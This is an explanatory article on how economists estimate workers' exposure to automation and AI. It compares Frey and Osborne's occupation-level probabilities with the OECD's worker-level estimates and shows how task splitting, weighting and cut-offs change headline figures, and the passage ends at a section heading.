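# How the Division of Work into Tasks Changes Estimates of Exposure to Automation

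## What exposure estimates measure and how they are made

An exposure estimate measures how much of people's work a technology could do or greatly speed up. Economists usually build one from a list of the things people do at work. They judge each item against what machines or AI systems can do, then combine the judgements into a score for each occupation (a job category in official statistics, such as paralegal or general office clerk). The headline figure is usually the share of workers whose occupation scores above some cut-off.

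*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations and put about 47% of US employment at risk. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, an OECD working paper, found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries. Differences between countries look too small to explain the gap, since the OECD figures include 6% for Korea and 12% for Austria. The choice of what to rate can also change an estimate this much. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single probability, whereas the OECD paper allowed for the different tasks that workers in one occupation do.

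The question matters outside economics because many organisations act on these figures. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) names the OECD, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum as bodies that rely on task-based exposure frameworks to describe which workers AI may affect. California has a public tracker of unemployment insurance claims among workers highly exposed to AI. AI companies use the ratings too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, maps conversations with Claude to occupational tasks. Its published measure gives a task credit only if a set of exposure ratings from 2023 scored that task at one half or more, however often people bring it to Claude.

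### What exposure means

Those 2023 ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues, whose definition of exposure is used in much of the later work. A task, meaning a described piece of work within an occupation, is exposed if access to an AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. The definition leaves open who does the work afterwards. For example, drafting is exposed if a paralegal can use AI to do in one hour what used to take three, even though the paralegal still does the drafting.

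Automation is a narrower idea than exposure. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, use the word only for AI systems that act without human approval and replace human labour on a task. They call it augmentation when AI helps a person who stays responsible for the decisions. Many exposure scores combine the two. The 2023 ratings gave general pediatricians a score of 48%. Mouchel and colleagues suspect this is too high even as a measure of what AI can do, and it was not a forecast that machines would take over half of the work.

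Exposure also does not show that anyone will adopt the technology. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measures assess whether automation is feasible and ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely and how fast it is. An employer may leave a fully automatable task to people if wages are low and the system is expensive to install.

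Exposure is even less directly linked to job loss. An exposed occupation can gain jobs if cheaper output raises demand enough, and an occupation with low exposure can disappear. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) gives the example of typewriter mechanics. Their skills were no longer needed once offices moved to personal computers, even though nobody had built a robot to adjust springs and clean typebars. A task-by-task rating of the mechanics' work would not have revealed this risk.

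Researchers also disagree about what "exposure" means. According to the ILO brief, some treat it as a risk of automation, others as a potential for augmentation, and others simply as potential for change, while policymakers often use the three meanings interchangeably. Different measures can also correlate with wages in opposite directions. Occupations that Frey and Osborne scored as high-risk tend to pay less (the correlation with wages is −0.56), while occupations that Eloundou and colleagues scored as exposed tend to pay more (0.42). Part of this difference comes from the technology considered, since the experts Frey and Osborne consulted assumed that machines would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work.

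Researchers disagree about how much to trust these scores. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the US economic research organisation Equitable Growth, calls them conjecture, not measurement. Mouchel and colleagues treat a score as a measurement of something nobody can observe directly, so its makers have to argue for its validity. The second view seems more useful. Experimenters can check at least some of the ratings by timing people on a single task with and without AI. The totals are much harder to test, because they also depend on how researchers divide, weight and add up the work.

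### The list of work that most studies use

Most researchers take their list from O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Putka and colleagues, who reviewed the field for the centre that develops the database, found that 16 of their 19 core studies used it in some way. O*NET 31.0, released in August 2026, has titles for 1,016 occupations and detailed data for 923. The data for 912 occupations come from workers and occupational experts, according to the release notes in O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

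Below the occupation, the database describes work at four levels of detail.

| Level | Entries in release 31.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General work activity | 41 | Getting information |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Study details of artistic productions |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Review art or design materials |
| Task statement | 18,838 | Deliver messages and run errands (general office clerks) |

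The three levels of activity form a tree. In O*NET's *DWA Reference*, each detailed work activity (DWA) belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to exactly one general activity. A task, however, can involve several detailed activities, and each detailed activity appears in eleven or twelve tasks on average, which gives O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* 24,087 links. Occupations therefore share activities, while a task statement nearly always belongs to just one occupation. Rating the 2,087 detailed activities takes far less work than rating every task, but a single rating of "proofread documents" then applies wherever the activity occurs, in a law office or a warehouse.

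The counts change slightly with each release, so studies report different totals. Eloundou and colleagues rated 19,265 tasks, and Mouchel and colleagues rated 18,796 from release 30.2.

An occupation has about 20 task statements on average. O*NET OnLine, the database's public site, lists 20 for general office clerks, an occupation with 2,646,000 employees in 2024. Clerks operate office machines; answer telephones and take messages; deal with customers' questions, orders and complaints; keep filing, inventory, mailing and database systems up to date; compile and file records; search files to respond to requests; handle the mail; compute, record and proofread data; manage schedules and calendars; type and edit correspondence; order supplies; deliver messages and run errands; handle money, basic bookkeeping and banking; send out bills and checks; process forms and expense reports; direct lower-level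 clerks; prepare agendas and take minutes; train other staff; count, weigh or measure materials; and troubleshoot equipment.

The statements vary widely in how much work they cover. One consists mostly of errands, while another combines cash handling, bookkeeping and bank transactions, which the site's list of detailed activities lists separately. The official description of the occupation begins with duties "too varied and diverse" to fit any specific clerical occupation, so two people with this job title may share few tasks.

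Workers and experts rate the relevance, importance and frequency of each task. O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a task as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise. O*NET's task list does not give hours, so anyone who wants to know how much of the week a task takes has to infer it from the frequency ratings or in some other way.

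The list is also limited by its age and geography. Release 31.0 brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, and ratings for the rest come from earlier releases. The ILO brief notes that a list of current tasks cannot show work that a new technology will reorganise or create, and that people with the same job title may do quite different things in another country.

### From the list to a headline figure

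A simplified, invented example can show how an estimate is made from start to finish. The clerk in this example works 40 hours a week and has four tasks instead of twenty.

| Task | Hours a week | Time share | Rated exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling records | 20 | 50% | No |
| Drafting letters | 10 | 25% | Yes |
| Entering data | 6 | 15% | Yes |
| Meeting visitors | 4 | 10% | No |

Researchers first choose the unit that they will rate. An estimate's granularity is how finely the work is divided, and it ranges from whole occupations, as in Frey and Osborne, to single task statements. Between these, as Putka and colleagues document, Kochhar used the 41 general work activities, Tomlinson and colleagues the 332 intermediate ones, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues 2,069 detailed ones. Felten and colleagues rated 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, instead of tasks. For the clerk,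 the unit is the task, and the 40 hours are divided into four tasks, though a different division would give a different list.

Each unit then needs a score. The simplest scheme, used for the clerk's ratings, gives 1 to exposed units and 0 to the rest. Eloundou and colleagues add a middle value. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could speed it up enough by itself, one half if the system would also need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The value of one half is a convention. Mouchel and colleagues test every value from 0 to 1 and argue that no data can settle how much the tasks that need additional software should count. The scores may come from people, a language model, the overlap between task descriptions and AI patents, or records of what people ask chatbots to do.

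Researchers then give each unit a weight, which sets how much it counts within the occupation. If every task counts equally, each of the clerk's four tasks has a weight of 25%. If weights follow working time, handling records has a weight of 50% and meeting visitors 10%. Other studies use the importance ratings, and Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

Adding up is then plain arithmetic. With weights *w* that sum to 1 and scores *s*, an occupation's exposure is

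exposure = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

With equal weights, the clerk's exposure is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or 50%. Weighted by time, it is 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 0, or 40%. The task ratings are the same in both calculations, but the results differ because the two exposed tasks make up half of the clerk's four tasks and take 16 of the 40 hours.

Even the 40% overstates the time that AI would free. A task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, so if the clerk used AI for all 16 exposed hours and it only halved the time, the clerk would save 8 hours, or 20% of the week. The saving would be larger if AI cut the time by more than half, and zero if the employer never bought the software.

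In the last step, researchers use occupation scores to estimate how much of the workforce is exposed. They set a cut-off, call the occupations above it exposed or at risk, and add up the people who work in them. An OECD study from 2018 counted a job as highly automatable when its estimated probability of automation was over 70%. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) reports that about 14% of jobs in the participating countries met this threshold. Kochhar used a relative cut-off, labelling the top quarter of occupations "most exposed", so the number of occupations with that label does not depend on what AI can do.

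A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in the number of workers counted as exposed. Suppose that an occupation counts as exposed when it scores at least 50%, and that all 2,646,000 general office clerks in the United States had the invented clerk's week. The headline figure would include all of them with equal weights and none with time weights, although AI could speed up the same 16 hours of each clerk's work in both cases.

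## Rating whole occupations or each worker's tasks

The gap between 47% and 9% is probably the best-known disagreement about exposure, and the unit that each study rated seems to explain only part of it. The studies also differ in their data on workers and in the statistical model that turns those data into probabilities. Later researchers changed some of these things one at a time, and the most direct test suggested that the unit accounts for the smaller part of the gap. People still usually attribute the gap to the unit, as *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) does.

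Almost every figure in the dispute is based on judgements that machine-learning researchers made at a workshop in Oxford in 2013. They were judging the machines of the time, so the percentages are now out of date. The comparison of methods is still useful, because anyone making a new estimate has to choose whether to rate whole occupations or each worker's tasks.

### How 70 labels became 47%

Frey and Osborne rated only 70 of their 702 occupations by hand, choosing those they felt most confident about. With the researchers at the workshop, they judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks of each job, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if the equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise. They allowed for employers simplifying some tasks to suit a machine. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) lists the 37 occupations that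 got a 1, including cashiers, file clerks and taxi drivers, and the 33 that got a 0, including plumbers, lawyers and childcare workers.

To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings that they could compare across all of them. The ratings stood for three obstacles, which they called engineering bottlenecks, that they expected to hold machines back for a decade or two: handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity, and social skill. They used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped positions for handling; originality and knowledge of the fine arts for creativity; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others for social skill. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and open-heart surgery of a high one.

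A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, did the rest. Frey and Osborne's classifier gives each occupation a hidden score *f*. Occupations with similar ratings get similar scores, and an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones gets a score near zero. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 0.85 gives 70%, and a score of 4 gives 98%.

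They trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier averaged 0.894. Logistic regression, a simpler model in which each rating moves the score by a fixed amount per point, averaged 0.827.

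The classifier also rescored the 70 labelled occupations, and its ratings sometimes differed from the experts' labels. For example, Osborne and Frey (2018) recounted in *Automation and the future of work* that the experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier rated them as automatable because they resembled other automatable occupations. Frey and Osborne then called every occupation with a probability above 70% high-risk and counted everyone who worked in one, which came to 47% of US employment. Another 19% was in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% was in occupations below 30%.

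Frey and Osborne's method gives a whole occupation a 1 or a 0 at the start, and at the end it counts either everyone in the occupation or nobody as at risk. They acknowledged that their probabilities did not capture variation within an occupation.

Coelli and Borland question the labels. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1 (automatable), although their O*NET tasks include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to financial systems. The labellers' own rule, applied strictly, would have given a 0 to any occupation with even one task that machines could not do. The labellers also assumed that the data already existed, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. These are good reasons to think that 47% was too high even for the technology of 2013. But they do little to explain why later estimates were so much lower, because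 the main ones started from the same labels.

### Scoring each worker

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that employers automate tasks, not occupations, and that people in the same occupation often do different things. They used PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people how often they do things at work such as giving presentations, selling or using their hands. An activity is scored 1 if the person does it daily, 1/2 if at least weekly, 1/7 if at least monthly, 1/30 if less often and 0 if never.

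The three economists gave each American respondent the probability that Frey and Osborne had calculated for that person's occupation. They then fitted a model that predicts this probability from the person's reported activities, education, income, sex, firm size and other characteristics, and used the prediction as the person's own risk of automation. Nobody judged whether a machine could do these activities. A bookkeeper who often tries to influence other people gets a lower risk than one who does not, because across the whole sample people who do more of this tend to be in occupations with lower probabilities.

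The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so several automation probabilities could apply to each respondent. For example, a respondent's group might contain three detailed occupations with probabilities of 98%, 80% and 30%. The economists first give all three equal weight and fit the model. If the model predicts 75% from the respondent's answers, they give the 80% more weight and the other two less. They then refit the model and repeat these steps until the weights settle.

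They counted a job as high-risk if its predicted risk was at least 70%, the same cut-off Frey and Osborne used. By this measure, 9% of jobs in the United States were high-risk, the same as the average across the 21 countries. Most of the differences between countries came from differences between workers in the same occupational group, not from the mix of occupations. Austria's share was 3.2 percentage points above the US share. Differences between Austrians and Americans in the same occupational group added 3.3 points, and the mix of occupations subtracted 0.1.

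A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), reported that the US share fell from 38% to 9% when the analysis accounted for the different tasks within occupations and kept everything else the same. This comparison starts at 38%, so nine points of the 38-point gap between the 47% and 9% estimates must come from something else.

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, a later OECD paper, again used PIAAC but stayed closer to Frey and Osborne's method. They used more detailed occupation codes and survey questions that matched the three obstacles to automation. They started from the original 70 labels rather than the finished probabilities, and left out sex and other personal characteristics. According to GeekWire, they fitted their model to the answers of 4,656 people, all in Canada, which had the largest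 sample. They then applied it to 32 countries.

The 14% of jobs with an estimated automation risk above 70% represent more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor. The share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia, and was 10% in the US.

Other researchers have obtained similar figures. Temizel (2020), in *Who is at risk of automation?*, rebuilt the model because Nedelkoska and Quintini had not discussed how well it performed or whether Canada was the best country to train it on. The rebuilt model gave 14% across 33 countries and 10% for the United States. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, applied a similar method to a different survey of European workers and also found 14%. The low figures therefore do not depend on one team or survey, but they do not independently confirm one another, because they all rely on similar methods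 and the same Oxford judgements.

### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey accepted that data on individual workers have merits, and had admitted from the start that their own probabilities left out differences within occupations. But they did not believe these differences could explain a gap as large as the one between 47% and 14%.

Frey and Osborne first objected to the use of personal characteristics in the 2016 estimate. They argued that if income and education help to predict risk, an accountant's job becomes safer after a raise, and a taxi driver with a doctorate is less likely to lose work to a self-driving car. They had found that people in high-risk occupations tend to earn less, and they complained that the new model used this result as an input. The complaint seems fair. Pay may be related to the tasks a person does, but an employer choosing which work to automate has no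 reason to consider a worker's sex. Still, removing these characteristics may not change the result much. Nedelkoska and Quintini left them out, and their US figure was 10% instead of 9%, although they also changed other parts of the method.

Osborne and Frey also argued that people with the same job do mostly the same work. They wrote that a cashier's job is much the same in any shop, and that all truck drivers will be exposed to autonomous vehicles once those vehicles arrive. They asked the OECD to publish the spread of risk within each occupation. In 2020, Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had still not published enough data to show that variation within occupations explained the gap.

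The 2016 paper contains mixed evidence on this point. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation. In a separate US survey, which Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used because it recorded detailed occupations, only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. This looks like a real difference between people with the same title. Retail salespeople had a probability of 92%, and only 4% of them worked without group work or face-to-face contact. If dealing with customers protects a sales job, then 92% was too high for nearly everyone in the occupation, and a better label would have fixed the mistake without data on individual workers.

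Osborne and Frey also argued that differences between workers may not last. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different tasks depending on the soil and the weather, yet in rich countries nearly all of them ended up using tractors. Employers can redesign work to suit a machine, and a task that protects someone today may then disappear. This is a good argument against treating a 9% figure as a long-run limit. However, it does not show how many jobs machines could have done as employers organised them at the time, which is what the survey data describe.

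Finally, Frey and Osborne argued that their classifier predicted unseen labels more accurately than the OECD's simpler model, as measured by AUC. They took this as a reason to trust their classifier, including its tendency to put most occupations near 0% or 100%.

The higher AUC shows that the classifier ranks occupations better, but the headline figure depends on how many probabilities are above 70%. Moving every probability halfway towards 50% would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged but sharply reduce the share above 70%. The test also uses labels for whole occupations, so it cannot show whether two bookkeepers face different risks.

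### Separating the unit from the model

Because each respondent's risk is a prediction, the low figures could come from the model instead of from differences between workers. Suppose that 100 people work in two occupations of equal size, with automation probabilities of 90% and 10%, and that everyone within an occupation does the same work. At a 70% cut-off, half of the workers are at high risk. Now suppose that a model predicts these probabilities from survey answers that only partly distinguish the two occupations. If the model pulls its predictions towards the average of 50%, they might be 66% and 34%. The average risk is unchanged, but the high-risk share falls from 50% to 0%.

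Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, used new expert judgements and PIAAC data to test how much the choice of model affects exposure estimates. In the winter of 2017–18, they asked 35 machine-learning specialists and representatives of Austrian companies about the most common occupations in Austria. For each occupation, the experts answered yes or no to whether technology would take over a significant part of its typical tasks within ten years.

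The researchers turned the answers into labels in two ways. For a yes/no model like Frey and Osborne's, they labeled an occupation 1 or 0 only if at least 75% of the experts agreed, which left 45 occupations. For a fractional model like the one in the 2016 paper, the label was the share of experts who said yes. For general office clerks, 75% said yes, so the label was 1 in the yes/no model and 0.75 in the fractional one. For accountants, 63% said yes, so the researchers left them out of the yes/no model and labeled them 0.63 in the fractional one.

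The researchers fitted both models to German respondents, because only the German data had detailed occupation codes, and then used them to predict the risk for 2,051 Austrians. They also ran the fractional model with each occupation's median answers, which treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work.

| Model | Data on tasks | Austrian jobs above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Each worker's own answers | 45% |
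| Fractional | Each worker's own answers | 12% |
| Fractional | Median answers for the occupation | 20% |

The 45% comes from each worker's own answers but is still close to Frey and Osborne's 47%, so data on individual workers are not enough to produce a low figure. Changing the labels and the model lowered the share by 33 points, while using each worker's own answers instead of the occupation's median answers lowered it by 8. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed between the two models. The probabilities moved towards the average, as in the invented example.

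The 33 points come partly from the choice of training data, as well as from the mathematical form of the model. The yes/no version leaves out occupations that the experts disagreed about, so it is trained only on the clearest cases. Its figures moved towards the fractional ones when Lorenz and colleagues included every occupation on which a majority agreed, and rose when they required 90% agreement. Frey and Osborne likewise labelled only the occupations they felt sure about, which probably explains at least part of their classifier's confidence.

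Different models can also give similar results. Coelli and Borland kept Frey and Osborne's 70 labels and nine ratings but replaced the original classifier with two versions of logistic regression. With the same cut-off and only employees counted, these versions put 54% and 55% of jobs at high risk, compared with 48% for the original classifier. A less flexible model therefore does not always reduce the share.

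In the two studies that measured the effect directly, rating each worker's tasks instead of whole occupations lowered the estimated share exposed to automation by 8 points in Austria, from 20% to 12%, and by 29 points in the United States, from 38% to 9%. Part of the difference is that the Austrian fractional model had already lowered the share to 20%, which left less room for a further fall. The relative reductions were 40% in Austria and about three quarters in the United States. The studies also used different labels, countries and occupation codes. Both found that the share falls when workers in the same occupation can have different scores, but neither gives a figure that would hold for every data set.

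Coelli and Borland argue that the US figure of 9% is low mainly because the data mixed unlike occupations together, not because people in the same occupation differ. PIAAC sorted respondents into only 39 occupational groups, and a single average risk for a group containing both lawyers and file clerks would hide the difference between them. This grouping probably contributed to the 9%, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer occupation codes and still got 10% for the United States.

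Nedelkoska and Quintini's results make the choice of model seem less important than the Austrian test suggests. They trained on yes/no labels, as Frey and Osborne did, but put only 14% of jobs above a 70% probability of automation. Yes/no labels produce a high share only if the other information clearly separates the jobs labelled yes from those labelled no. The Austrian model used 40 activities, education, age, firm size and other characteristics, and its labels covered only the clear cases. Nedelkoska and Quintini used a smaller set of questions about the obstacles to automation, which probably separated the jobs less clearly.

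Their results differ from Frey and Osborne's much more on how many jobs are very likely to be automatable than on how many are more likely than not to be. They put 14% of jobs above a 70% probability of automation and another 32% between 50% and 70%, for a total of 46% above 50%. Coelli and Borland calculate that Frey and Osborne's probabilities put 64% of US employees above 50%. Frey and Osborne's share is therefore about 1.4 times as large at a cut-off of 50%, but more than three times as large at 70%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different countries.

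It is harder to say which set of probabilities is closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues prefer the lower figures because the fractional model predicted unseen cases better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with slightly above 0.6 for the yes/no model. But the fractional model predicted a share of experts, while the yes/no model predicted a 1 or a 0, which is harder to match closely. The fractional model's advantage may therefore be smaller than it looks.

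Two bookkeepers may answer a survey differently because their jobs differ, or because one counts a chat with a colleague as cooperation and the other does not. Both kinds of difference make the answers less useful for predicting the occupation's label, which moves the predictions towards the middle, but only real differences between jobs are a reason to think that fewer jobs are at high risk. To separate the two, researchers could survey the same people twice and see how often their answers change, or have experts judge the tasks that each person reports.

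Most later studies rate the tasks on a single list for each occupation. This avoids inferring a worker's risk from a label for the whole occupation, but it again assumes that everyone with the same job title does the same work. O*NET lists 13 tasks for economists, while *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) identifies 24,048 distinct tasks in a sample of 2,818 economist vacancies, or eight to nine per vacancy. Some of this variety is only wording, because two employers can describe the same duty differently, and a job advert does not record what the person ends up doing. Even so, an estimate based on the O*NET list gives all 2,818 jobs the same score.

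## Short task lists and long ones

Long task lists often give different exposure figures from short ones, partly because they split the same work into smaller tasks and partly because they describe different work. A longer list also shifts any average that counts every task equally, but weighting tasks by time removes this effect.

### How splitting a task changes its rating

Suppose AI could save the invented clerk 8 of the 20 hours spent on records, 6 of the 10 spent on drafting, all 6 spent on data entry and none of the 4 spent with visitors. If a task counts as exposed only when AI could save at least half the time it takes, drafting (60%) and data entry (100%) count, but records (40%) and visitors (0%) do not. Drafting and data entry take up 16 of the clerk's 40 hours, so the clerk's exposure, weighted by time, is 40%.

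Researchers could split "handling records" into 8 hours of updating the database, which AI could do, and 12 hours of dealing with paper files, which it could not. The 8 database hours would then count and exposure would rise to 60%, even though the clerk's week and the technology had not changed. If the researchers instead split drafting into 6 hours of routine letters and 4 hours of letters that only the clerk can write, those 4 hours would stop counting and exposure would fall to 30%.

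| Tasks split | Hours counted as exposed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 6 = 16 | 40% |
| Records only | 8 + 10 + 6 = 24 | 60% |
| Drafting only | 6 + 6 = 12 | 30% |
| Records and drafting | 8 + 6 + 6 = 20 | 50% |

Only the last figure equals the share of the week that AI could take over, 20 hours out of 40. A yes/no rating rounds a task that AI could do 40% of down to zero, and one that it could do 60% of up to 100%. Splitting the task removes this rounding, and the resulting change in measured exposure is the rounding effect.

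The effect of splitting a task on an occupation's estimated exposure depends on the task's share of working time, *w*, and the fraction of the task that AI could take over, *p*. Rated whole, the task adds *w* to exposure if *p* is at least one half, and otherwise adds nothing. Split into pieces that AI could do either completely or not at all, it adds *w* × *p*. Splitting therefore raises exposure by *w* × *p* if *p* is below one half, and otherwise lowers it by *w* × (1 − *p*). For the clerk, splitting records adds 0.50 × 0.40, or 20 percentage points, and splitting drafting removes 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 points.

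Splitting work into smaller tasks can therefore raise or lower the exposure estimate, depending on the work. A care worker whose every task includes a little paperwork would probably look more exposed after splitting, because the paperwork would start to count. A copywriter whose every task includes a little negotiation with clients would probably look less exposed. Splitting makes little difference for tasks that AI could do almost entirely or hardly at all. The largest errors come from tasks near the cutoff for counting as exposed, where a yes/no rating can be wrong by up to half of the task's time share.

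A partial split can also overstate exposure. Suppose the researchers divide the 20 records hours into 10 hours of updating, of which AI could take over 6, and 10 hours of searching, of which it could take over 2. Only updating passes the line, so the clerk's exposure rises from 40% to 65%. If they keep splitting the records work until AI could do each piece completely or not at all, exposure falls to 60%.

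The threshold for counting a task as exposed also matters. If a task counts only when AI could do all of it, splitting it can never lower the estimate, because the whole task counted only if every piece did. Splitting can never raise the estimate if a task counts whenever AI could do any part of it. If raters instead gave the percentage of time saved, and judged it perfectly, splitting would change nothing, since 40% of 20 hours is 8 hours however the hours are divided.

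### The same tasks rated whole and in parts

Raters make mistakes, and their ratings can depend on how much work they judge at once. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; revised November 2026) tested this on 19,281 O*NET tasks by having three language models rate each task as a whole and also rate its parts.

Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each task into three to six subtasks, about five on average, and estimated each one's share of the task's time. This produced 99,157 subtasks. The model's instructions were to describe what a human worker does, regardless of what AI could do, and to avoid listing tiny steps. Dominski and colleagues ran the split only once, so all three models rated the same subtasks.

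The worked example is the tax preparer's task of preparing returns for individuals or small businesses. The table shows Claude's estimates of how much time AI could save on each part, first with reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step but need a person to run the process) and then with AI agents that carry out several steps on their own.

| Subtask | Share of the task's time | Time saved with reasoning models | Time saved with agents |
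|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 55% | 60% |
| Enter the data into tax software | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Review the completed return | 15% | 60% | 65% |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| Authorize the return for submission | 8% | 30% | 35% |
| Whole task | 100% | 48% | 55% |

Dominski and colleagues did not apply a half-time line to these numbers, but doing so shows the rounding effect in real ratings. When the task is rated as a whole, it counts as not exposed to reasoning models, which save 48% of the time, and as fully exposed to agents, which save 55%. A gain of 7 percentage points in time saved therefore raises measured exposure from 0% to 100%. When the subtasks are rated separately, exposure rises from 60% to 80%. Rating whole tasks can thus make steady progress look like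 a sudden leap for one task and like no progress for another. Even the 80% is well above the 55% of time saved, because AI could do only part of each subtask and each subtask is still rounded to either fully exposed or not exposed.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages three ratings: the share of time AI could save, the share of the work it could complete without a person, and the share on which people have no lasting advantage. All three models gave higher scores when they rated the parts.

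| Model | Mean score, rated in parts | Mean score, rated whole |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 40.9 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.7 | 33.7 |

The gap between the two methods ranges from 2.0 points for GPT to 14.5 for Claude. By comparison, the highest and lowest of the three models differ by about 6 points under either method. For Claude and Gemini, splitting tasks moved the average more than changing the model would have.

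The half-time line cannot explain this gap, because the models rated whole tasks in percentages. One possible cause is that two of the three questions had yes/no answers for subtasks. If AI could complete a subtask to a professional standard, all of the subtask's time counted, even if a person would still check the result. In the tax example, agents could complete 80% of the work alone but save only 55% of the time. The models also answered the three questions in separate prompts for subtasks but in a single prompt for whole tasks. So the test changed more than the size of the unit but, unlike other comparisons, it kept the tasks, models and definitions the same.

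It is not clear that the higher scores are more accurate. The two methods rank tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.87. When Gemini rated 1,000 tasks a second time, its whole-task ratings were slightly more consistent than its subtask ratings (0.99 against 0.97). Subtask ratings are finer, with Claude giving 726 different values for time saved when it rated parts and 44 when it rated whole tasks. Subtask ratings also predict actual use a little better. Across 141 occupations, the rise in the subtask score from pre-chatbot machine learning to reasoning models has a correlation of 0.74 with the share of workers who use generative AI, compared with 0.70 for the whole-task score. For GPT alone, however, the whole-task score did better. Either method works for ranking occupations, but anyone reporting a level of exposure should say which method produced it.

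### Lists taken from job adverts

Researchers can collect descriptions of particular jobs instead of splitting O*NET's tasks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies. Eight language models scored each task from 0 to 1 for the share of its content that current AI systems could perform, and the researchers averaged the scores. For three job titles, they compared the results with scores based on the task lists in O*NET and ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations.

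| Job title | Job adverts | O*NET | ISCO-08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.39 (0.11), from 24,048 tasks | 0.53 (0.11), from 13 tasks | 0.61 (0.07), from 12 tasks |
| HR managers | 0.35 (0.10), from 33,978 tasks | 0.32 (0.13), from 23 tasks | 0.40 (0.11), from 11 tasks |
| Lawyers | 0.36 (0.11), from 34,700 tasks | 0.42 (0.18), from 15 tasks | 0.38 (0.17), from 10 tasks |

The number in brackets is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For the adverts, the mean and standard deviation are both averages over the individually scored roles.

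The choice of list makes a large difference for economists, who score 0.39 with the adverts and 0.61 with ISCO-08. For lawyers, the three scores are within 0.06 of each other. The adverts give the lowest score for economists and lawyers but the middle one for HR managers, so they don't shift scores in a consistent direction.

This is weak evidence about the size of tasks, because the adverts do not describe each job more finely. The economists' adverts contain between eight and nine tasks each, fewer than the 13 on O*NET's list. The total is large because it covers 2,818 vacancies. The sources differ in the work they describe. The adverts cover economists in the British government, O*NET covers economists in the United States, and ISCO-08 has to cover economists anywhere. The weights differ as well. For the adverts and O*NET, each task counts three quarters as much as the one before it, so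 the first of O*NET's 13 tasks makes up about a quarter of the score. The ISCO-08 tasks count equally.

The comparison shows how much a single list for each job title leaves out. Differences between tasks within the same role account for 65.3% of the variation in exposure across the Civil Service, while profession and grade together account for only 4.0%. These shares depend partly on how finely the adverts describe the work, because merging two unlike tasks hides the difference between them. But the number of tasks extracted from an advert explains only about 2% of the variation in scores within a role, so long adverts are not the main reason for the spread.

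Extracting tasks from text also requires deciding where one task ends and the next begins. When a person and the model read the same 200 job descriptions, the person found an average of 8 tasks in each and the model found 12. Two teams could therefore start from the same descriptions and end up with one list 50% longer than the other.

### The ILO's Polish task list

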